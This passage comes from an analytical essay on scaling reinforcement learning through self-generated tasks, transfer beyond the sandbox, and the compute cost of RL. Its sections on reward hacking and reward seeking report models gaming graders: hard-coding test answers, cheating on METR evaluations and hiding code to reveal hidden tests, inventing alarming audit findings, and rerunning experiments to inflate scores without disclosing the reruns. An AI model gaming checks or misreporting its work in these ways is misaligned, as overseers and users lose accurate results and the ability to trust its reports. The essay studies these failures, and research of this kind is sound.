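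Their experiments showed a milder form of the problem. When they told the proposer only to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The solver learned more when they told the proposer to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes from the repository's history. The usefulness of the tasks therefore depended partly on human-written instructions.

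Rewarding the proposer for bugs of suitable difficulty made little difference. Rewarding it only for valid bugs worked almost as well, perhaps because a success rate based on eight attempts is too noisy to learn much from. In *Absolute Zero*, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the average score only from 46.8 to 45.4. Fresh tasks did help, since a solver trained only on bugs from earlier self-play runs did worse than one whose proposer kept changing. But the runs were short, so the proposer had little time to improve or go wrong.

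### Keeping the proposer on course

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the loop for much longer. Their 7-billion-parameter model tried to prove as many as it could of 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each problem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a related one that was meant to be easier.

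A third copy of the model, the Guide, rated each new problem:

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The Guide score depends on a problem's relevance to the unsolved problem, rated from 0 to 5, its complexity, rated from 0 to 4, and its redundancy, which is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. A problem with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets a Guide score of zero, and so no reward, even if its difficulty is ideal. The proposer's reward is the Guide score multiplied by a difficulty score. The difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds, but it is zero for problems that the solver never solves or finds among the easiest. For example, a problem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy gets a Guide score of 6. If the solver succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, the reward is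 6 × 0.75 = 4.5.

Without the Guide, the proposer degenerated after about 4 million generated attempts. The share of its problems whose conclusions strung many claims together with "or" rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could solve many more of these problems than of the guided ones, but it solved fewer of the original problems. A large supply of tasks at the right difficulty therefore did not reliably show how much the solver was learning.

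Bailey and colleagues fitted the same kind of S-curve as Khatri and colleagues, and estimated a ceiling of 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of about 53 problems. That gap is small, since refitting the curve to random halves of the data typically moved the ceiling by about 1.1%. The guided version's lead at every point in training is more convincing.

Both versions did much better than RL on the original problems alone. The guided version's ceiling was 7% higher than RL's, and it passed RL's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, it had solved more problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could solve with four attempts at each. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that RL alone had never solved, though it had made about 8 million attempts by then, compared with 4 million for RL.

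These gains lasted a long time, but the measure is generous because it counts a problem as permanently solved after a single success, so the total can never fall. The share of problems solved within eight fresh attempts also rose steadily, which suggests the model was improving and not just getting lucky. The fitted curve nevertheless levels off with about a third of the problems unsolved. Some of these may be impossible because of mistakes in translating them into Lean. The researchers expect that the Guide, whose weights never change, would also need to learn before the method could solve the hardest problems.

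Freezing the proposer prevented it from degenerating, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer produced. The number of useful new problems fell, and the solver ended up performing worse than in both versions with a trained proposer, though still better than with RL alone. Training the proposer therefore mattered more here than in the shorter experiments.

The solver can also stop the loop. Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, the loss function that reached a high ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. The solver's attempts quickly became so alike that, on nearly every problem, they either all passed or all failed. This left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from, and self-play reached about the same ceiling as CISPO without self-play. A simpler loss function, which trained only on successful proofs of problems the solver proved at most half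 the time, kept the attempts varied enough for the loop to continue.

### When the solver keeps failing

In software repair, the loop can stall at the start because the solver rarely succeeds. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 groups of four attempts by a 30-billion-parameter coding model at repairing injected bugs. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and all four passed in 3. Only the other 13 groups, which had both passes and failures, gave any learning signal.

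Groups of only four attempts make the problem look worse, because a solver that can fix a bug 10% of the time will still fail all four attempts about 66% of the time. A teacher model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fixed the bug at least once in four attempts for 17 of the 47 groups in which the solver had always failed.

Liang and colleagues used the teacher as follows:

1. The proposer injects a bug, and a program checks that it breaks the intended tests and no others.
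2. The solver attempts the repair four times. Unless it always succeeds, the teacher makes four attempts too.
3. If the solver always fails and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the solver learns to imitate the teacher's successful repairs.
4. The solver then tries the tasks again. RL uses those with mixed results on which the teacher still does better.
5. The proposer earns a reward if its bug qualifies for either kind of training.

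The researchers started from 101 real software issues and compared this method with two others. One was self-play in the style of Wei and colleagues, and the other was the same self-play with a teacher's repairs added but without the new rules for choosing tasks and rewarding the proposer. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Pro tasks that each solver completed:

| Round | Self-play alone | Self-play with a teacher | Full method |
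|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 28.6 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 29.9 | 31.7 |

Self-play alone gained 0.9 points over two rounds, or about 7 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, while the full method gained 3.2 points. The self-play gain is barely distinguishable from no improvement, because the standard deviation between repeated evaluations was more than a point. Even the self-play version may have had outside help, because round 0 refers to a model that had already imitated successful attempts by Kimi K3, a stronger model.

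The experiment was also very small. In the first round after the initial imitation, RL used nine groups of attempts with mixed results, while Wei and colleagues used 512 GPUs and gained 7.8 points on the same benchmark with a different model. The comparison is good evidence that a teacher helps when successes are scarce, but it is little evidence of how far self-play could go with more compute.

A teacher doesn't have to be better overall than the solver it trains. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter teacher that solved 192 of 688 tasks, slightly fewer than the solver's 195. After training, the solver solved 208. The teacher could help because it solved some tasks that the solver had failed. A much stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, led to slightly worse results than the usual teacher (31.1% compared with 31.7%).

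The researchers then gave the full method more source tasks and continued each run until its score on a separate development set stopped improving.

| Source tasks | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| 400 | 32.6% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 16.1% |

With 101 source tasks, the extra rounds raised the SWE-bench Pro score only from 31.7% to 32.0%. Using 1,000 source tasks added another 1.3 points, but the score on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks was lower than with 101. The teacher scored 38.5% on SWE-bench Pro and 42.1% on Terminal-Bench, so the solver levelled off well below the teacher.

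### Making existing environments harder

A model can change the environments of existing tasks instead of inventing new ones. The original goal stays the same, so there is no need to write a new grader.

*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to make environments harder in stages, each building on the last. In one task, the agent has to compare customer, bank and invoice records and report any discrepancies. At first it can just open three files. After the first change, it must look up links and prepare an export before it can see the records. The second change adds an archive and a damaged index that the agent has to rebuild, and the third adds obstacles in how the data are encoded. After each change, a program checks that the original information can still be recovered.

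DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used three tool calls on the original task and scored 0.98 out of 1. On the final version, it made 171 calls, ran out of turns while still collecting the records, and scored zero. Its success rate across 105 workplace tasks fell quickly:

| Maximum number of changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 17.1% |
| 3 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 4.8% |

Making tasks harder is therefore easy, since three changes were enough to take most tasks from easy to nearly impossible for this agent. Stronger agents could still learn from the final versions, on which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time and Claude Opus 5 29%.

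The added difficulty is narrow, though, like adding digits to a multiplication problem. When Jing and colleagues removed the extra links and preparation steps from 15 of the hardened tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The additions had made it harder for the agent to reach the records, but not to compare them.

Training in these environments was still useful. The researchers trained small models to imitate 8,428 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's attempts, taken from either the original or the hardened environments. On unmodified tasks, the models trained on the hardened environments scored 7 to 15 points higher than those trained on the originals in all nine comparisons. The models may have learned to keep track of their work from the longer procedures. The training was a single round of imitation, so it doesn't show whether RL in ever-harder environments would keep producing gains.

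In *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model studies an agent's successes and failures, diagnoses a weakness, changes the environment to target it, and runs the agent again to check that the new version is challenging but solvable. If the agent's task is to put a clean mug on a desk, for example, the model might hide the mug in a drawer so the agent has to search for it. If the agent is failing, the model can clean the mug in advance to shorten the task. In the main experiments, the same model diagnosed the weaknesses and performed the tasks, so no stronger teacher was involved.

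On SWE-bench Verified, the agent's score rose from 47.7% to 54.8% as the number of adapted environments grew to 300, and it was still rising at that point. With the same number of unmodified environments, the score reached 52.1%, and with automatically generated bugs it reached 50.4%. However, the improvement came from 15 pieces of written advice drawn from the agent's attempts, and its weights never changed, so the curve doesn't show how long RL could keep improving an agent.

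Huang and colleagues also ran a small RL experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model. On familiar kinds of household task, the model's success rate was 87.9% after training in adapted environments and 81.4% after training in the originals. Adapted environments led to a slightly lower success rate on unfamiliar kinds of household task (88.8% compared with 89.6%) and a higher one on simulated shopping tasks (67.4% compared with 66.0%).

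### Where the new information comes from

A model that sets its own tasks still needs something to tell it what it doesn't know. The source differs from method to method:

| Method | Sources of new information | How far the gains went |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Python's outputs | Smallest model plateaued; larger ones still improving after 200 steps |
| Wei and colleagues | Real code and its tests | Improved over a 150-step run |
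| Bailey and colleagues | Lean's proof checker, existing problems, a rubric written by people | Lasted 200 rounds, with a fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | Real software issues, their tests and a teacher's repairs | Levelled off at 32–33% |
| Jing and colleagues | Existing tasks, another model's attempts | One round of imitation |
| Huang and colleagues | Existing environments and their graders | Still rising at 300 environments, with fixed weights |

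None of these methods has shown RL gains that continue without levelling off. The two longest tests of the loop, on theorem proving and software repair, suggest that the gains have a limit, and the other RL runs were too short to rule one out.

A test suite or proof checker can show that an answer is correct, but not that the task was worth practising. People still supplied much of that judgement. Bailey and colleagues, for instance, wrote their Guide's scoring rules after a long trial run in which they read the proposer's problems and noted their flaws.

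The third premise, that developers can supply fresh tasks of suitable difficulty, is therefore strongest for software repair and formal mathematics, where models can already produce many of the tasks as long as developers keep adding new repositories, problems or teachers. The premise is much weaker for work that is hard to grade automatically, such as market analysis.

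## Whether gains carry over to work outside the sandbox

Models can already write many of their own practice tasks in software repair and formal mathematics, but most jobs consist of other work. The fourth premise is that sandboxed practice also makes models better at that work. Researchers call improvement on tasks unlike the training tasks "transfer".

### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose an agent has practised repairing bugs in Python libraries. The practice might also make it better at:

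- new tasks of the same kind, such as a bug in a library it has never seen
- new kinds of task, such as reconciling two spreadsheets
- real work with unclear goals, such as deciding how a hotel's ageing booking system should change

Good evidence shows that gains carry over to new tasks of the same kind. For example, Xiaomi's model improved in harnesses it had never used, and *Qwen-CUA* improved on held-out computer tasks. Gains carry over less reliably to new kinds of task. Xu and colleagues' training raised a model's average score but made the model much worse at telecom customer service.

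Real work with unclear goals is the hardest to train for. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown of Prime Intellect describes tasks where people can recognise good work afterwards but can't write a complete scoring rule beforehand. For example, a hotel manager might know after a month whether a new booking system was an improvement. An agent building the system would first have to find out what the receptionists need and which of their complaints matter, and that part of the job is rarely scored in a sandbox.

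### How reward hacking inflates a curve

An agent's training scores can rise without any improvement outside the sandbox if it learns to satisfy the grader without learning to do the task. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the grader tests the program on three lists. The agent can write a program that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers. The program passes every test but can't sort any other list. This is called reward hacking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely do this, and that they also train on test data and play down problems in their work.

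The training method can't tell the trick from an honest solution. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, two by sorting and two by printing stored answers, all four get the same advantage of +1.73. The trick may even spread faster than the skill, because it works on any task with predictable tests, while honest solutions differ from task to task. Over a long run on 100 such tasks, the results might look like this:

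| Compute | Solved honestly | Passed by a trick | Recorded pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| 10× | 49 | 3 | 52% |
| 100× | 51 | 13 | 64% |
| 1,000× | 46 | 30 | 76% |

The recorded pass rate rises by a constant 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, but the number of honest solutions levels off and then falls.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

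Hacking also distorts the tests that outsiders use to measure progress. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI launched the model with a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 88.8, compared with 88.0 for GPT-5.5, and acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats. A little undetected cheating could produce a lead that small, though neither report shows that it did.

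Better graders can help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then for results on targets with a planted behaviour. The model hacked both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. In a third design, a judge compared two investigations of the same target, and half of the training used harmless targets so that false alarms counted against the model.

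In this version, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0, and rarely raised false alarms. It also did well on harder targets in different agent software. The result is encouraging for work without an answer key, although the researchers had planted the hidden behaviours themselves, an advantage most offices lack.

### The gap between simulation and reality

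An agent can also solve every task honestly and still fail outside the sandbox because the sandbox is inaccurate. Robotics researchers call this the simulation-to-reality gap. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, explains it by comparing walking with hammering. The start-up Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without adjustment. In an older experiment, a simulated hand learned by trial and error to hammer with an awkward grip. Walking is easier to simulate because, as one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything." A hammer shifts in the hand, and a small error in simulating friction can produce a technique that works only in the simulator.

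Lee argues that Go, programming and mathematics have exact rules, and that in mathematics the Lean software can check proofs. Most white-collar work involves other people, whose reactions are very hard to simulate. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause the massive disruption that many people expect in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, makes a more general objection. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. They consider any simulation of the world "microscopic". A simulator will leave out details such as the wear in a robot's motors or what an investor is thinking during a meeting. They argue that agents therefore have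 to keep learning from the real world after training ends, whereas the weights of today's language models stay fixed during use.

Javed adds that simulators depend on human experts. Someone training a drone to navigate by echolocation, as a bat does, must first work out what to simulate. Generating fifty different simulated worlds wouldn't help if none included the right details.

Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, offered self-driving cars as a counterexample, because several companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adjusted them for real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators, find where they differed from real driving, and fix them, probably several times. Javed accepts that simulation is useful but wants agents to build their own simulators from experience so they can correct the errors themselves.

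Both sides accept that practice in a simulator can teach real skills, but they disagree about whether people can keep enough simulators accurate. Kyle Vedder, who works on robot learning, is more optimistic. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to learn as language models did, first through large-scale imitation and then through RL, in simulators that draw on real-world data.

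Sutton's objection is weak for a coding sandbox, which runs the same programming language as a real company's computers, but much stronger for a sandbox where a model plays the customer. Developers can also use results from real use to correct the training. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese summary of a discussion among three AI researchers, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said that Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours and deploys it if it has improved.

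O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates by imitation, models start to lose general abilities they learned earlier. RL changes the weights less, so it protects those abilities but adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, another of the researchers, said that a base model trained indefinitely will eventually saturate, which is why companies keep training new ones.

### Whether broad training brings broad ability

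Amodei responds that developers don't have to simulate every task, because RL on varied enough tasks should generalise, as pre-training did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. In the February interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled giving a model from that period a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect doing a simple linear regression, although it had never seen those data.

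Patel, the interviewer, objected that a model that generalised this well shouldn't need so many specially built environments. He added that people learn from both work they can check and work they can't. Amodei replied that Anthropic already saw substantial transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, though he had some doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He thought that if the forecast failed, it would be because models had mastered the checkable tasks but only part of the rest.

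The comparison with GPT-2 has a weakness, because training environments don't get their variety from the same source as web text. Vedder points out that almost every new web page contained something new, so collecting more pages kept adding to what a model could learn. Generated environments often repeat one another, and He and colleagues' generator produced no new structures after 384. People also wrote web pages for their own reasons, at no cost to AI companies, whereas developers have to build or buy environments.

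Pre-training could make up for some of this. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL can teach a model to use different strategies from its pre-training for different problems. If RL mostly selects strategies, a modest range of environments may be enough to improve agents at many kinds of work. But the benefit depends on how varied the pre-training data were, so it would be greater for work that people have written about in detail than for skills they usually teach in person.

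In the September 2026 discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, while a lasting gap between simulation and reality prevented the same progress elsewhere. Millidge thought this unlikely because RL already generalises in practice.

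Schulman agreed with Millidge and said that each new model astonishes people, then starts to seem dumb after about a month of use. A model's weakest abilities, such as judgement and checking its own work, limit what it can do, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

An agent's coding ability could keep growing while its usefulness on a project levelled off. Suppose coding takes 60% of the time on a project, and learning what the client wants and judging the results take the other 40%. If an agent makes only the coding 10 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/(0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2 times as fast. If it makes coding 100 times as fast, the project becomes about 2.46 times as fast, and the limit is 2.5 times, however fast coding becomes.

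Amodei could reply that even partial transfer raises this limit. If the agent also halved the time needed for the other work, the limit would double to 5 times. O'Neill's account of RL gives another reason for caution about declaring a limit, because an ability that seems absent today may appear quickly. Success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during training, and the overall curve looks smooth because it averages many such jumps. But O'Neill was describing tasks used in training, so this doesn't show that abilities will also appear where nobody trains them.

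Millidge and Schulman were both explaining how progress might fail, not predicting that it would. 张 reports that Schulman thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all computer-based intellectual work within three or four years.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on small interactive games without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and is scored on how efficiently it does so compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

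Training is only one influence on these scores. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to its weights, when the setup kept its private reasoning and summarised its history. The official setup had discarded that reasoning after every action and later dropped older actions too. The setup still mattered in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. But the setup can't explain the difference between under 1% and 79% if both scores come from the same standard one.

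Practice on similar puzzles could account for much more of the improvement. Developers can learn what the test is like from the public games and use software to generate thousands of others, as DeepMind did with XLand. Memorising answers would help little, because the ARC Prize Foundation keeps some games unpublished for its official scoring. But an agent could still learn a general method, such as trying each control once, noting what changes and guessing the goal.

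If that is what happened, the rise shows strong transfer to new tasks of the same kind, since the rules differ from game to game. It would be much weaker evidence that practice in coding or office sandboxes teaches an agent to handle unfamiliar tasks. Outsiders don't know how many such games the models practised on. A company could test this by training two copies of a model, one with no puzzle games in its RL, and comparing their scores. If the copy without puzzles scored nearly as well, the transfer would be broad.

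### Mathematics and research

Mathematics provides better evidence, because developers can't train a model on the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. One example is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

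These results show that models can do more than repeat the kinds of solution they met in training. The models also did more than search for counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The results are only partly due to RL, since pre-training also improved and companies spent heavily on computing while the models worked on the problems.

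In mathematics, however, a proof checker such as Lean can pick out a rare correct answer, and most other work has no equivalent. Suppose a model can prove a theorem in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and Lean will identify it. A model that writes one excellent business plan in 1,000 is far less useful, because nobody can easily pick out the good one. The same underlying ability may therefore achieve little in a field without such a checker.

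Epoch AI tested models on AI research, which lies between mathematics and an ordinary office job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), it asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

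Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after adjusting for its method making training slower. A more generous assessment, without that adjustment, would put it at 35%. Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. Epoch considers this behavior likely reward hacking. In a real laboratory it would be expensive, because someone would have to check every result.

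The models had a clear score to aim at, so vague goals can't explain the failure. Even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The models seem to struggle with choosing experiments, carrying them out and interpreting noisy results, which fits Schulman's remarks about judgement.

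Other tests had similar results. Prime Intellect ran its own research agents and found large differences between models in all three of these skills, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. MINT Research also describes an evaluation by CRUX, a Princeton project, in which human researchers rejected the papers agents wrote.

Epoch's test is limited evidence because it covered only one invention, and the two models that had to invent a method from scratch were no longer the newest when Owen and Bye published. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. An agent a few releases later could succeed where one failed in October, particularly if developers start using research projects as training tasks.

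The 2026 results support the fourth premise most strongly for work that someone can check quickly and reliably, even when the problem is entirely new. The support is weaker when feedback is slower and noisier, and weakest when people have to work out the goal as they go.

### When the agent works for the grader

Training on a wider variety of tasks should encourage broad transfer, but it may also encourage an undesirable general strategy called reward seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model works out what will score well and does it, whether or not that means cheating. A model that considers storing the test answers, then decides against it because a grader might notice, is reward seeking but not reward hacking. Its code is fine, but it might store the answers if it thought nobody would check.

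During training, a reward-seeking model can behave exactly like one that wants to do the task properly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart using saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training:

1. They made two copies of the same saved version.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty.
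3. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

If a model ignores the grader's wishes, swapping them should not make it more willing to break its promise when the grader rewards finishing. These are the percentages of attempts in which each copy broke it:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
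|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more often on average, although the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed much less during RL. This suggests the training made o3 more sensitive to graders in particular.

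*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not replicate the finding. Reward seeking may therefore depend on the model, the tasks or the amount of RL, but a single replication can't show which.

RL can spread a habit even when the grader never looks for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this using the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait. In its simplest form:

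change in a trait's average = covariance between the trait and relative success

Suppose 8 of 16 attempts pass, and thoughts about the grader appear in 6 of the passing attempts and 2 of the failing ones. If an update makes each passing attempt 10% more likely and each failing one 10% less likely, the share of attempts with such thoughts rises from 50% to (6 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.9)/16 = 52.5%. The share would rise by the same amount even if the thoughts did not help the attempts pass. In experiments on language models, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

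The variety of training environments affects which habits get the most reinforcement. If a run has 10,000 successful attempts, all from one environment, then all 10,000 can reinforce a trick that works only there. If the attempts are spread evenly across 100 environments, only 100 can reinforce a trick that works in just one of them, while all 10,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. Such strategies include reading carefully and checking one's work, but also working out what the grader rewards.

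Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified model, in which reward seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough. Real training may behave differently, especially if developers find ways to discourage reward seeking directly.

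Amodei's remedy for narrow skills is more variety in training, which could produce agents that are good at many kinds of work but also at getting high scores from many kinds of grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward seeking may generalise badly where nobody is grading or where the grader is easy to fool. A held-out test wouldn't reveal this problem, because it has a grader too. Developers could learn more by tracking an agent's work after delivery, for instance by checking whether its repairs are still in use six months later and how often people have had to redo them.

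## What the next tenfold of compute would cost and buy

The fifth premise is that the gains from the next increases in compute will be worth the cost, since companies will otherwise stop enlarging their training runs. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, published a detailed case against this premise. He accepted that RL had greatly improved language models, but argued that the cheap gains were nearly over.

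### Ord's argument

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compares two ways to spend compute on a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. A company can do more RL while training the model, or it can let the finished model think for longer each time someone uses it. The argument has four steps:

1. Multiplying RL compute brings smaller gains than multiplying thinking time by the same factor.
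2. RL was a bargain at first because it was a tiny part of the cost of training.
3. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, each further tenfold increase multiplies most of the training bill.
4. Further progress will therefore depend mainly on longer thinking, which companies pay for at every use.

The evidence for the first step comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on the AIME mathematics competition over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute. Longer thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 60/16.5 ≈ 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. Ord treats the RL slope as exactly half the slope for longer thinking, which gives 10,000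 times.

A later chart of o1 and its successor o3 shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, an average of 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The slope therefore held over a much wider range of compute than most published agent runs cover.

If the RL slope is half as steep as the slope for thinking, ten times more RL should help about as much as √10 ≈ 3.2 times more thinking. OpenAI's comparisons fit this, since o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had roughly ten times as much RL. On tests of coding and science, o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That comparison is weaker support, because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and infers a tenfold increase from the threefold pattern.

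The second and third steps are arithmetic. If pre-training takes 1 unit of compute, the total grows like this:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord suggested that going from o1 to o3 was like moving from the first row to the second, so ten times more RL added only about 9% to total training compute. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had reached the third row, with as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. From the third row, another tenfold increase in RL takes the total from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 10 = 11, or 5.5 times as much. That increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but Ord expected it to be "the end of the line for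 cheap RL-scaling."

Expensive RL can still be worth buying. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion on RL. Increasing that tenfold adds a one-time cost of $9 billion. Tripling the amount of thinking the model does gives roughly the same gain, but also triples the cost of running it. If the model would otherwise cost $4.5 billion to run over its lifetime, either option adds $9 billion. If the model is used more heavily than that, RL is cheaper. Ord notes that the leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them.

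In practice a company often pays for both RL training and longer thinking, because RL works partly by teaching a model to use longer thinking well. In one comparison of an early reasoning model with its base model, Ord attributes most of the improvement to the reasoning model thinking for about 30 times as long, and a smaller part to better answers at the same length.

Ord also estimates how much more compute RL would need to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord takes 100 times more training to be worth 1,000 times more thinking. Because the slope for RL is half the slope for thinking, RL would need 1,000² = 1,000,000 times more compute. This figure is very sensitive to its inputs. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search, so 100 times more training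 would replace 225 times more. Squaring that gives about 50,000, about a twentieth of Ord's figure. Either increase is far beyond any company's budget today.

### One bit per attempt

Earlier that month, Ord had proposed a reason for RL's inefficiency in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, the model predicts a token and is immediately shown the correct one, but an agent training on a pass-or-fail task may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback.

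Information theory measures this difference in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can already narrow down the choice. Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pre-training. A pass-or-fail score supplies, on average:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

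Here p is the pass rate. The result is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.14 at 2%.

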